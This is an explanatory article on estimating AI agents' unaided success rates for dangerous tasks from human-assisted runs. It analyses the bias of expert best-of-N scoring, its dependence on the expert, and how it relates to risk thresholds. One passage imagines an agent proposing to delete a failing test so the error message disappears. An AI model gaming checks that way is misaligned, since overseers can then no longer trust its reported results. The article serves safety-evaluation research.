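# Uncertainty and calibration in human-assisted estimates of AI capability

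## Why evaluators help an agent in order to measure it

A human-assisted estimate is an estimate of what an AI agent can do alone, based on tests in which a person helped it. An agent is a language model in software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. Evaluators help an agent when it rarely completes a task alone, because they can measure little from a test with only failures. A person gets the agent past the points where it would have got stuck, and the evaluators record how much help that took and lower the resulting figure to account for the help.

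Such estimates are mostly of interest for dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network or acquiring money and servers without supervision, where even a small chance of success may be unacceptable. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2024) proposed a set of methods for these cases. Six months later, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the methods on tasks easy enough that the estimates could be checked against unaided results.

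### Runs and success rates

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the task's starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit. The limit can be a number of messages or of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Højmark and colleagues allowed 30 messages and counted a run as a failure if the task was still unsolved by then. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a failed run on those tasks may reflect the budget rather than the agent's ability.

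Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because the model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, warned in its 2024 evaluation protocol that success can vary a good deal between repeated runs even when the temperature is zero.

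The end-to-end success rate is the share of unaided runs from the start of a task that succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish the observed rate from the true success probability, p, which is fixed but unknown for a given agent, task and grading rule. Evaluators estimate p by dividing the number of successes by the number of runs, N. If the runs are independent, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is its typical distance from p. With p at 0.5 and 100 runs, the standard error is five percentage points. This formula covers only random variation between runs on a single task. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and more runs on the same tasks do not show how well the agent would do on tasks outside the test.

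### The cost of plain repetition

The direct way to measure a success rate is to run the agent many times and count its successes. This gives the right answer on average, but if the success rate is p, it takes 1/p runs to expect one success. For a task that the agent completes once in 10,000 runs, that means 10,000 runs, or more than a year of machine time at an hour per run. Even then, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

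A single success would still be a poor basis for an estimate, because the standard error would be as large as the estimated rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about a million runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* for single model responses, which take far less compute than agent runs. They note that finding enough cases of an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may take on the order of a million samples.

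A thousand failed runs do little to show whether an agent's true success rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. If most runs fail at an early obstacle, they also leave the later stages of the task almost untested.

A success rate of 1 in 10,000 matters when someone needs only one success and can easily repeat the attempt. A thousand independent attempts at that rate have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one success. Liu and colleagues give a comparable figure for ordinary chat use. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

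### Forms of human help

In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N next actions at each step and an expert picks the first that seems to make progress. Højmark and colleagues used 16 proposals per step, sorted by the probability the model gave them. The model still produces every action itself, but the expert judges which one to keep, and on some tasks that judgement may be most of the difficulty.

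Evaluators can instead give the agent a prepared state, a starting point partway through the task that they set up by hand or copy from an earlier run that got that far. For example, an agent that never finds the password to a server can start already logged in, so evaluators can see what it would do from there. The agent gets no further help after the start.

Repair comes later in a run, after something has gone wrong. The person corrects a broken configuration file or restarts a crashed program, and the same run continues. Some repairs remove a fault in the test itself, which has no bearing on the agent's ability. METR asks evaluators to read the transcripts of unsuccessful runs to check that the failure did not come from the task, the scoring or the infrastructure. Other repairs do something the agent could not, and it can be hard to tell which kind a given repair was.

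Hints add information directly to the agent's instructions, anything from a rough plan to part of a working solution. Approvals help less obviously, since the person only permits or refuses an action the agent has proposed. But a refusal also gives the agent information, and it can save a run that would otherwise have ended in an irreversible mistake.

Helping an agent differs from elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools and surrounding software. The difference is sometimes small. One technique in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is to generate several candidate responses and choose the best, which closely resembles expert best-of-N. If a person chooses, the run is assisted. If a program chooses, and the same program would be present in real use, it is fair to treat it as part of the agent and count the run as unaided.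 Evaluators have good reason to work hard on elicitation before they turn to assistance. AISI cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from five to twenty times more training compute.

### The fallback order of 2024

Phuong and colleagues use their methods in sequence, moving to the next only where the previous one yields no estimate. They begin with end-to-end runs. If none succeeds, they divide the task into milestones, intermediate results that they assume every successful run must reach in a fixed order. They start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, measure how often it reaches that milestone, and multiply the rates.

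Helping the agent can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that the task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 consists of two milestones, each of which the agent passes once in 100 tries. A thousand complete runs would most likely produce no successes, but a thousand runs from the start of each milestone should produce about ten successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

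Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". They ran each model ten times from a prepared state before every milestone, and every run failed. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. An evaluator who started from a uniform prior on the whole-task success rate would need about 10,000 complete runs, all failures, to reach the same bound at the same 97.5% level. The 40 short runs per model support this bound only if the milestones are unavoidable and the prepared states resemble those an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues caution that the prepared states need not resemble them.

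When the agent makes no progress on a milestone even from a prepared state, the evaluators use expert best-of-N, in which an expert picks from several agent outputs. They convert these picks into expert bits, which measure how much the expert helped, and then convert the bits into a probability.

The last resort doesn't require a successful run. A person writes out a complete solution, and the evaluators compute the probability that the model would have produced it. They do this by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the solution's actions, given everything before that token (including the output of any tools). If the tools always respond in the same way, the product is the chance that the agent would write exactly this solution. The agent could also succeed with different file names or a different approach, so the product is a lower bound on its success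 rate.

This lower bound is usually very loose. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model would choose each with probability 0.9, the product is 0.9 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 10²³, although a model that predicts every token that well may be able to do the task. A lower bound is also little help in ruling out danger, because the true rate could be much higher. Under METR's protocol, evaluators must treat a model as above a risk threshold unless the whole confidence interval lies below it.

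### Repeatable and wrong

Statisticians distinguish several ways an estimate can go wrong. Bias is the gap between the true rate and the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their average. Calibration is agreement between estimated and actual success rates, so points on a chart of one against the other lie along the diagonal. Intervals are calibrated if they contain the true rate as often as stated, so 95% intervals should contain it about 95 times in 100. Reproducibility is whether another team following the published description would get a similar estimate.

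One task that Højmark and colleagues used shows how a reproducible estimate can be badly biased. The agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, succeeded in 96 of 100 unaided runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.004. This is because the scoring formula at least halves the estimate at every step, even when the expert accepts the model's first proposal, and eight halvings give 1/256, or 0.0039.

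If three teams repeated the exercise on a task this easy, all three experts would probably accept the first proposal every time, and all three teams would report 0.004. Their estimates would have no variance but would be too low by a factor of about 240. Ten plain runs would give a less stable estimate, perhaps 0.9 one day and 1.0 the next, with a standard error of six percentage points, but it would be far closer to the truth.

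Agreement between teams is therefore not evidence of calibration. To check calibration, evaluators need to compare the assisted estimate with a reliable end-to-end success rate, which they can measure only for tasks the agent completes reasonably often. The unaided rates in this experiment ran from 1% to 96%. An assisted estimate would be most valuable for a task with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but hardly anyone has the budget for the runs needed to check it.

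### Alone and with a person

An agent's capability when working alone is a different quantity from its capability when working with a person. METR's 2024 protocol covers systems that complete harmful tasks end to end "without humans being the bottleneck", including systems that hire or manipulate people on their own initiative. It excludes cases where a model gives a person advice or technical insight, and calls for evaluating those separately.

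Companies' risk thresholds follow a similar division. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models, the report on their tests that accompanied their release, ties the High threshold in biology to meaningful assistance for novices. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find and develop serious exploits "without human intervention".

Suppose that an agent completes a task once in 10,000 runs alone, and in half of its runs when an expert chooses its actions from a list. The second rate measures the agent and the expert together. A human-assisted estimate starts from these assisted runs and tries to recover the agent's success rate alone, so its accuracy depends on how much it discounts the assisted rate for the expert's help. The undiscounted rate also doesn't measure what the agent could do for a determined accomplice, who would hardly stop at choosing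 from a list and could write the difficult commands personally.

### Who uses assisted tests now

Graded help has played a part in at least one prominent decision since 2024. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes two simulated networks that a model had to attack. One imitated a small online retailer, and the other was a simpler network where the model had to gain higher privileges on a machine. The testers ran each under three conditions: with only the goal and an access key, with a rough plan added as a hint, and with partial code for the solution. They made 30 attempts per condition on the retailer and 16 on the simpler network.

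No model solved either network unaided or with hints, though o3 and o4-mini got noticeably further into the retailer's network with hints. With the solution code, both models solved both networks at a high rate. Because the models needed this code, OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations. OpenAI used the help to find out how much assistance a model required. It did not convert the help into a probability of unaided success, which expert best-of-N would do.

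Evaluators have tended to withhold help when testing newer models. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, on GPT-5.6 without giving the model a description of the flaw or access to the source code. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware in which the model received an objective but no guidance on where to look or how to attack. Such results are directly relevant to thresholds worded in terms of autonomy.

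It is unconfirmed whether any developer or institute used expert best-of-N itself in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still study the method, but when Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues returned to this family of evaluations in October 2026, they were still reanalysing results that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

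## How expert best-of-N turns choices into a probability

*GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, UK Government BEIS's public software version of tests that Google DeepMind ran in 2024, uses expert best-of-N only for milestones that the agent did not reach in any of its ten unguided runs. The tests involve tasks an agent would need to do to run and fund itself, such as installing a language model on a server or creating a Bitcoin wallet.

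At each step, the software gives the model the instructions and a record of everything so far, and draws N responses instead of one. Each response proposes a next action, such as a shell command. The software ranks the proposals by joint probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each proposal's tokens. Every extra token makes this product smaller, so short proposals tend to rank above long ones.

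The expert reads down the list and takes the first proposal that seems to make progress. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the record and asks for N new proposals. Both DeepMind's original tests and the experiment by Højmark and colleagues used 16 proposals per step. In the experiment, an assisted run succeeded if the agent submitted the correct final answer and failed if it submitted a wrong answer or used up its messages.

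### The charge for each choice

The evaluator records the position i of each proposal the expert takes, counting from one at the top of the list. Each choice adds log₂(i(i + 1)) bits to the run's total. The evaluator then converts the total into a probability by raising 2 to the power of minus that total, which is the same as multiplying together a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)) for each step.

| Index of the chosen proposal | Charge in bits | Factor |
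|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 1/20 |
| 8 | 6.17 | 1/72 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1/272 |

Suppose an agent needs four steps to start a web server. The expert accepts the top proposal at every step except the third, where the top two proposals would delete a file the server needs, so the expert takes the third proposal instead. The indices are 1, 1, 3 and 1. These choices count as 1, 1, 3.58 and 1 bits, about 6.6 bits in total, so the estimated probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/96, about 1%.

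UK Government BEIS's formula for the number of bits has a rounding-up sign around i(i + 1), inside the logarithm. The sign has no effect there, because i(i + 1) is always a whole number. A reader who assumed the sign was misplaced and rounded up the logarithm instead would count 7 bits for the same run and report a probability of 1/128.

### Where the formula comes from

The number of bits counted for each of the expert's choices comes from information theory. If an event has probability p, the best possible code uses −log₂ p bits on average to report that it happened, so less likely events take longer messages. To apply this to the expert's choices, the evaluator must assign a probability to each index before seeing any proposals. Phuong and colleagues gave index i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the top proposal gets 1/2, the next gets 1/6, and so on.

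Probabilities for a full set of alternatives have to sum to one, and these do if the list is endless. Each factor is a difference between two simpler fractions:

1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1)

The sum is therefore (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on. Everything cancels except the first 1 and the last fraction, which leaves 1 − 1/(N + 1) for a list of N proposals. With 16 proposals the sum is 16/17, and it approaches 1 as the list grows.

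Many other sequences also sum to one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but that sequence would give the sixteenth proposal a probability of 1/65,536 instead of 1/272. Højmark and colleagues consider 1/(i(i + 1)) a reasonable choice because it falls as the index rises, which gives less likely proposals a lower probability, and because it spreads the probability more evenly down the list than the powers of 1/2 do. But the formula is a convention and does not depend on how many proposals at a given step are good.

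The result, 1/96, is the chance of making exactly the expert's choices by picking at random from the same four lists, with a 1/2 chance of taking the top proposal, 1/6 for the next and so on. An unaided agent instead generates one action and carries it out, and it gets through the step if that action works. Twelve of the sixteen proposals at a step might have worked equally well, but the formula counts only the one the expert took.

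### Trivial steps

Every step adds at least one bit, even if the expert had nothing to correct. Accepting the top proposal eight times in a row adds 8 bits, while rejecting fifteen proposals at a single step and accepting the sixteenth adds 8.09 bits. These totals convert to nearly equal probabilities, 1/256 and 1/272, although the agent in the first case may have needed no help.

Højmark and colleagues use this minimum to argue that no general rule can convert expert bits into a calibrated probability. They imagine an easy task with few bits and a hard task with many, then add trivial steps to the end of the easy one, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds another bit but hardly changes the chance of success, and eventually the easy task has as many bits as the hard one.

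The easy task might have two steps, a total of 2 bits and an unaided success rate of 95%. The hard task might have a total of 10 bits and an unaided success rate of 1 in 1,000. Adding eight print commands to the easy task raises its total to 10 bits but leaves its success rate close to 95%. Any formula that uses only the total has to give both tasks the same probability, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them, however well it is fitted to past results.

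The same problem arises when agents divide up their work differently. An agent that writes ten routine commands into one script is penalized at least one bit, while an agent that sends them separately is penalized at least ten. At these minimums, the second agent's estimate is lower by a factor of 512. The effect is largest in long runs. A 30-step run gets an estimate below one in a billion even if the expert accepts every top proposal.

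Assigning the indices different probabilities would reduce the minimum penalty but not remove it. If the top proposal had a probability of 0.9, the penalty for accepting it would be only 0.15 bits, but twenty such steps would still lower the estimate to 0.12. The other fifteen proposals would have to share the remaining 0.1, so the penalty for a real correction would rise. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect that a different choice might help slightly without solving the problem.

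### The missing importance weight

Importance sampling is a standard way to study rare events. The statistician samples from an altered process in which the event happens more often, then multiplies each result by an importance weight to correct for the change. The weight for an outcome x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in the original process and q(x) is its probability in the altered one. If the altered process makes an outcome ten times as likely, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/10.

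Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N has the same structure. The expert's choices make success more likely, and the factor 1/(i(i + 1)) takes the place of the importance weight. At a step where almost any action makes progress, the expert's choice has almost no effect, so the weight should be close to 1, but the factor is never more than 1/2.

In a simple model, the correct weight at any step is s, the share of the agent's generated actions that the expert would accept. Suppose the agent alone produces a particular acceptable action with probability p. If the expert goes through an endless list of generated actions in random order and takes the first acceptable one, the acceptable actions keep their relative odds but their probabilities now sum to 1, so the expert takes that action with probability p/s. The weight is the agent's probability divided by the expert's, which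 is s whichever acceptable action the expert takes.

Importance sampling also requires that the altered process can reach every kind of success. A competent expert never picks an action that breaks something, so assisted runs don't include cases where the agent makes a mistake, notices it and recovers. The estimate would miss those successes even with the correct weights, and the omission could be large for agents that are good at correcting their own errors. The estimate also depends on the expert, because the share of actions that counts as acceptable depends on who is judging. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the accuracy of any agent tested with people depends partly on those people's skill.

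### Easy steps cause most of the bias

The same model shows how far the method's factor falls short on average. Let q = 1 − s be the share of unacceptable actions. The expert takes proposal i if it is acceptable and the i − 1 proposals above it are all unacceptable, which has probability sqⁱ⁻¹. The mean factor is the sum of sqⁱ⁻¹ × 1/(i(i + 1)) over all i.

To find the sum, split 1/(i(i + 1)) into 1/i − 1/(i + 1) as before, and use the standard series q + q²/2 + q³/3 + … = −ln(1 − q), which equals −ln s. The terms with 1/i add up to −(ln s)/q, and the terms with 1/(i + 1) add up to (−ln s − q)/q². Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by s gives

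mean factor = s(q + s ln s)/q².

| Share of acceptable actions (s), equal to the correct weight | Mean factor | Correct weight divided by mean factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.466 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 1.04 |

Under these assumptions, the bias comes mainly from easy steps. The mean factor is nearly right at a step where only one action in a hundred is acceptable, but it is too low by a factor of two where almost every action is acceptable.

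The errors multiply over a run. If a task has 21 independent steps, twenty at s = 0.99 and one at s = 0.01, the agent's true success rate is about 0.8%. The average estimate is about 8 in a billion, which is a million times too low. The hard step accounts for only 4% of error in that figure, and the twenty easy steps for the rest.

Subtracting one bit from every step would remove the penalty for the top proposal, but it would make the estimate much too high for a task with several hard steps. The subtraction doubles every factor, which corrects the easy steps, but at s = 0.01 it raises the mean factor to 0.019, almost twice the correct weight.

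Only one formula based on the index alone has a mean of s for every s. Let f(i) be the factor for index i. For its mean to equal s, the sum f(1) + f(2)q + f(3)q² + … must equal 1 for every q, so f(1) must be 1 and all the other factors must be 0. A step then passes if the first randomly drawn proposal is acceptable and fails otherwise, which is the same as an unaided run. A better estimate needs more information from the expert, so the Expert Completion Ratio, a later method, has the expert count all the acceptable proposals.

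Single results also vary widely around the averages in the table. At s = 0.01, the median index is 69, which gives a factor of about 1/4,800, roughly a fiftieth of the correct weight. The mean is close to 0.01 only because an acceptable proposal occasionally turns up near the top. More than three quarters of the mean comes from the 3% of runs in which one of the first three proposals is acceptable. An evaluator who does only three assisted runs will probably see no such runs and report a figure that is far too low.

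### Sorted lists of sixteen

The real procedure violates both of this model's assumptions, random order and an endless list, because the software sorts the proposals by probability and there are only 16 of them. The formula for the mean factor therefore explains why the method goes wrong but cannot be used to correct published results.

Sorting can raise the estimate as well as lower it. Suppose the model writes the right command 10% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes one of thousands of different wrong commands. Each wrong command is much less likely than the right one, so the right one goes to the top of the list whenever it appears and gets a factor of 1/2. It appears at least once among 16 proposals about 81% of the time. If the other runs count as zero, the mean factor is 0.41, about four times the correct weight of 0.1.

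If the right action is unusual or takes many tokens to write, it will tend to appear further down the list, and the factor will be lower than in the random case. So although an expert best-of-N estimate is usually too low, it is not a lower bound on the agent's success rate. Whether it is too high or too low for a given task depends on how many steps are easy and where the good proposals fall in the list.

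### The ten-task test of 2024

Højmark and colleagues compared expert best-of-N with unaided results on ten tasks, using GPT-3.5 for four and GPT-4o for six. Both models are now old, but the one-bit minimum would apply to any model. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and involved work such as debugging a script or calculating quantities from a spreadsheet. They ran each task 100 times unaided and three times with assistance, and judged the unaided runs only by the final answer.

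| Task | Model | Unaided success rate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.055 |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.138 |
| Secret santa | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.017 |
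| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.000 |
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.008 |

All ten estimates were too low. The closest was too low by a factor of about four, on "Agent script", where the agent had to modify a program twice. The estimate for "Freon volume" was too low by a factor of about 450, and the one for "Marathon pace" by a factor of at least 500, since it rounded to zero.

The estimates also put the tasks in the wrong order. "Agent script", the hardest task, got a higher estimate than three of the four easiest. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.06, where 1 means the order is right and 0 means there is no relationship. An evaluator comparing tasks by their scores would have learned almost nothing about which ones the agent could do.

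"Double then double" shows the effect of the minimum charge most clearly. Højmark and colleagues did not publish the expert's choices, but the reported 0.004 matches choosing the top proposal at each of the eight milestones, so the expert probably never corrected the agent.

Most of the tasks were too easy to test the method well in its intended use. In DeepMind's sequence, an agent gets expert help only after ten failures, and only "Agent script" would normally have reached this stage. At its success rate of 3%, ten failures in a row happen about 74% of the time. At 25%, the next lowest rate in the table, they happen about 6% of the time.

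The estimate of 0.8% for that one task could still be correct, because three successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%. The case against using the method on hard tasks therefore depends more on the mathematics than on this experiment. The mathematics is fairly convincing because a hard milestone usually includes easy steps. For example, an agent may fail to install a program because of one difficult command among a dozen routine ones. The routine commands alone add at least 12 bits, which reduces the estimate by a factor of at least 4,096.

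### Failed assisted runs

An agent can fail even when an expert chooses its actions. Højmark and colleagues left such runs out of the average because a probability of zero corresponds to infinitely many bits. An evaluator who averages probabilities instead of bits can avoid this problem by counting failed runs as zero.

Leaving out the failures raises the estimate. If one run scores 1/8 and two fail, the average is 0.125 without the failures and 0.042 with them. With three runs and at least one success, the estimate can at most triple. Excluding failures therefore can't explain why the ten estimates were too low. If Højmark and colleagues excluded any failures on these tasks, counting them as zeros would have made the gaps larger.

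For very hard steps, the effect can be large enough to reverse the error. For example, if a task has a single step at s = 0.01, the list has 16 proposals in random order, and a run fails when none of them is acceptable, about 85% of assisted runs fail. The remaining 15% have an average factor of 0.062, because an acceptable proposal among the first 16 cannot score below 1/272. Leaving out the failures gives an estimate six times too high, while counting them as zeros gives 0.0093, close to the true rate of 0.01. If every assisted run fails, the method has nothing to average and gives no estimate.

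The result also depends on whether the probabilities or the bits are averaged. Suppose two runs use 2 and 8 bits, which correspond to probabilities of 1/4 and 1/256. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.127, while averaging the bits gives 5, which converts to 1/32, or 0.031. Højmark and colleagues do not specify which they averaged, so another team could follow their description and get a figure several times higher or lower.

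### Bits as a measure of help

The method is useful for exploring what an agent can do. It works on tasks with no fixed sequence of milestones, such as fixing several bugs in any order. It also reveals rare behaviour. If the model proposes a workable attack once in sixteen tries, the expert will usually find it and can see what the agent does next, while most unaided runs would have tried something else.

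Højmark and colleagues also say the method has lower variance than plain repetition, though their proof covers only the milestone method. Some of the lower variance comes from the bias, since estimates that are always close to zero cannot vary much. The main practical drawback is the time it takes the expert, who may have to read up to 480 proposals in a run of 30 steps.

These strengths don't depend on converting the bits into a probability. UK Government BEIS present expert bits as a way to distinguish agents close to having a capability from agents far from it, and their instructions include no conversion. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the DeepMind figures as expert-help scores, and used only the unguided runs to calculate new risk bounds from the same evaluation.

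The amount of help an agent needs is useful to know in itself, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a test to measure it. The agent starts without help, and a person becomes more involved in each new round, first only approving or rejecting actions and later giving advice, until the agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold. The result is the lowest level of involvement at which the agent passes that threshold. The test doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, beyond the success rate measured in the unaided round.

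Expert bits offer a finer scale than a few levels of involvement, but the total is hard to interpret because every step adds at least one bit. Subtracting one bit per step makes sense when measuring help, because the result no longer has to match a success rate. Choosing the top proposal eight times in a row then scores zero, choosing the sixteenth proposal once scores 7.1 bits, and the web server run, with indices 1, 1, 3, 1, scores 2.6. An agent that scores zero may still have had some help, since the most probable of sixteen proposals may be better than the one it would have produced alone. Publishing the full list of indices would be even more useful, because readers could see where the agent got stuck and apply whatever formula they preferred.

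These scores are comparable only if most other conditions stay the same. If two agents attempt the same milestone with the same software and expert, and one needs 2 bits above the minimum while the other needs 20, the first is probably closer to succeeding without help. A low score may also matter to a safety decision even if it isn't converted to a probability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent that can earn money once a user grants a simple approval has, in practice, similar risks to one that needs no approval.

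## How the result depends on the overseeing expert

In expert best-of-N, the expert is instructed to take the first proposal that seems to make progress, but two qualified experts can have different ideas of what counts as progress and stop at different places in the same list. Expert dependence is the change in an estimate when a different qualified expert oversees the runs. If the estimate changes, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, because the agent's unaided success rate doesn't depend on who oversees the assisted runs.

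### What the expert decides at each step

Installing a missing program is clearly progress, but listing the files in a folder may or may not be. An expert who counts harmless exploration as progress will often accept the top proposal, which contributes a factor of 1/2. If the useful action is then first on the next list, the two steps together give 1/4. A stricter expert who keeps reading the first list and finds the useful action in fourth place gets 1/20.

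The expert also has to choose how far ahead to look. If a program fails a test, the top proposal might be to delete the test. An expert thinking only about the next step might accept this because it removes the error message, but one thinking about the final answer would see that the fault is still there. Run limits complicate this judgement, since a sound but slow approach can use up the 30 messages that Højmark and colleagues allowed.

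An agent can recover from some errors. If it mistypes a command, for example, it will usually see an error message and correct itself at the next step. If the expert accepts the mistyped command and the correction is at the top of the next list, the estimate for the two steps is 1/4. If the expert rejects the command and takes the second proposal instead, the estimate is 1/6. Accepting the error therefore raises the estimate here and keeps the run closer to what the agent would have done alone, but it lowers the estimate if the agent keeps repeating the mistake.

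When none of the sixteen proposals looks useful, the expert can abandon the run or accept a harmless action and hope for better proposals next time. If one proposal in 100 is useful, a list of sixteen contains a useful one about 15% of the time, and five lists contain at least one about 55% of the time. Each harmless action at least halves the estimate, so a patient expert may end up with a very small probability where an impatient one has a failed run. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages, so under their rule the impatient expert's run would not lower the estimate.

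### Why qualified experts decide differently

An expert who is less skilled in the task's subject will reject some valid commands because they look unfamiliar. If one proposal in ten is acceptable at a given step, and the list is long and in random order, the mean factor is 0.083 for an expert who recognises every acceptable proposal and 0.060 for one who recognises seven in ten. Over five such steps, the second expert's estimate is lower than the first's by a factor of nearly five. A less skilled expert may also accept commands that look right but fail, which leads to more dead ends.

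Skilled experts can overlook approaches they did not expect. Højmark and colleagues expected the agent to solve one of their maths problems in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. An expert skimming a list for the usual units could easily have missed that proposal.

Whether the expert knows the solution matters most when the proposals look equally good. For example, an agent might have one chance to name the right file out of sixteen, with a list of proposals that contains each file once, in random order. Alone, it would be right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. An expert who knows the answer always picks it, and the factor averages 1/17, or 5.9%, which is nearly correct. An expert who doesn't know the answer takes the top proposal, gets a factor of 1/2 and is right 1/16 of the time. The average is then 3.1% if failures count as zero, and 50% if they are left out, which is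 eight times too high.

Knowing a solution can also make an expert's judgment worse. Someone who has written or studied one solution may look for its next step and reject actions that lead to the same result by another route. The people who design a task are often the easiest experts to find, and they always know a solution, so evaluators should report whether the expert had seen one.

An expert may have to read 480 proposals in a single run, so fatigue is likely. A tired expert may accept the top proposal to finish sooner, or skim past a good one in twelfth place. These lapses push the estimate in opposite directions, so their net effect is hard to predict. If an expert tests one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, fatigue may also account for some of the difference between the models' scores.

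The displayed order affects the result because the expert stops at the first acceptable proposal. If the proposals in positions 1, 4 and 9 of the sorted list are all acceptable, an expert who reads down the list takes the top one, for a factor of 1/2. If the software shuffled the display but still calculated the factor from the sorted position, the expert would be equally likely to meet any of the three first, and the average factor would be 0.19. An expert who ignores the instruction to take the first acceptable proposal and looks for the best one will also tend to go further down the list.

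### Two experts and one set of proposals

Differences between experts can matter a lot. For example, an agent has to repair a script that adds up a shop's monthly sales, and two experts see the same four lists of proposals. One expert is lenient and accepts anything likely to work, while the other is strict and wants careful engineering.

| Step | Lenient expert's choice | Strict expert's choice | Lenient factor | Strict factor |
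|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: run the script to see the error | 2: read the script before running it | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1: edit the script directly | 3: save a copy, then edit | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1: run the whole script again | 2: test the edit on ten rows | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1: submit the total | 1: submit the total | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whole run | | | 1/16 | 1/864 |

Both runs end with the right total, and neither expert has made a mistake. But the lenient expert's choices give an estimate of 6.3% and the strict expert's give 0.12%, a 54-fold difference. These estimates correspond to 4 and 9.75 expert bits.

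Taking the second proposal instead of the top one always divides the estimate by 3, taking the third divides it by 6, and taking the fourth divides it by 10. These factors multiply across steps, so an expert who takes the second proposal at ten steps where a colleague would take the first reports an estimate about 59,000 times lower.

The lists in the example were chosen to produce a large gap. A more typical case again has long lists in random order, with a lenient expert who accepts 90% of proposals and a strict one who accepts 50%. The mean factors per step are then 0.466 and 0.307, so the average estimates differ about 5-fold after four steps and 65-fold after ten. Even a moderate difference in standards can therefore change the estimate for a long run by one or two orders of magnitude.

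### After the first different choice

In a real test, the two experts would see different lists once they chose different actions, because the agent bases its proposals on what has happened so far. If they have a 95% chance of agreeing at each step, they have a 21% chance of making the same choices throughout a 30-step run.

A lenient choice can later lower the result by more than it first raised it. If the direct edit at the second step damages the script, the repair might be eighth in the next list, where the factor is 1/72. The choices 1, 1, 8, 1 give 1/576, almost as low as the strict expert's result. The damage could also leave the agent with no workable proposal.

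The treatment of failed runs has a large effect on the comparison. Suppose one of the lenient expert's three runs succeeds at 1/16 and the other two reach dead ends, while all three of the strict expert's runs succeed at 1/864. The lenient expert's estimate is 54 times the strict expert's if the evaluator leaves out failures, and 18 times if failures count as zero. Leaving out failures favours experts who take risks, because their successful runs score well and their dead ends are ignored.

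An evaluator can't correct for this afterwards by asking another expert to mark the recorded lists. The marks show where that expert would first have chosen differently, but not what the agent would have done next. To compare the experts' estimates, the evaluator has to have each expert oversee complete runs.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and shared error

Experts disagree when they apply different standards, as the lenient and strict experts do. A single expert can also choose differently from the same list on another day. Both problems make results vary, so an evaluator can detect them by repeating the test, but this does not reveal an error that every expert makes in the same direction. If all of them reject a valid method because it is new to the field, their estimates may agree closely but all be too low.

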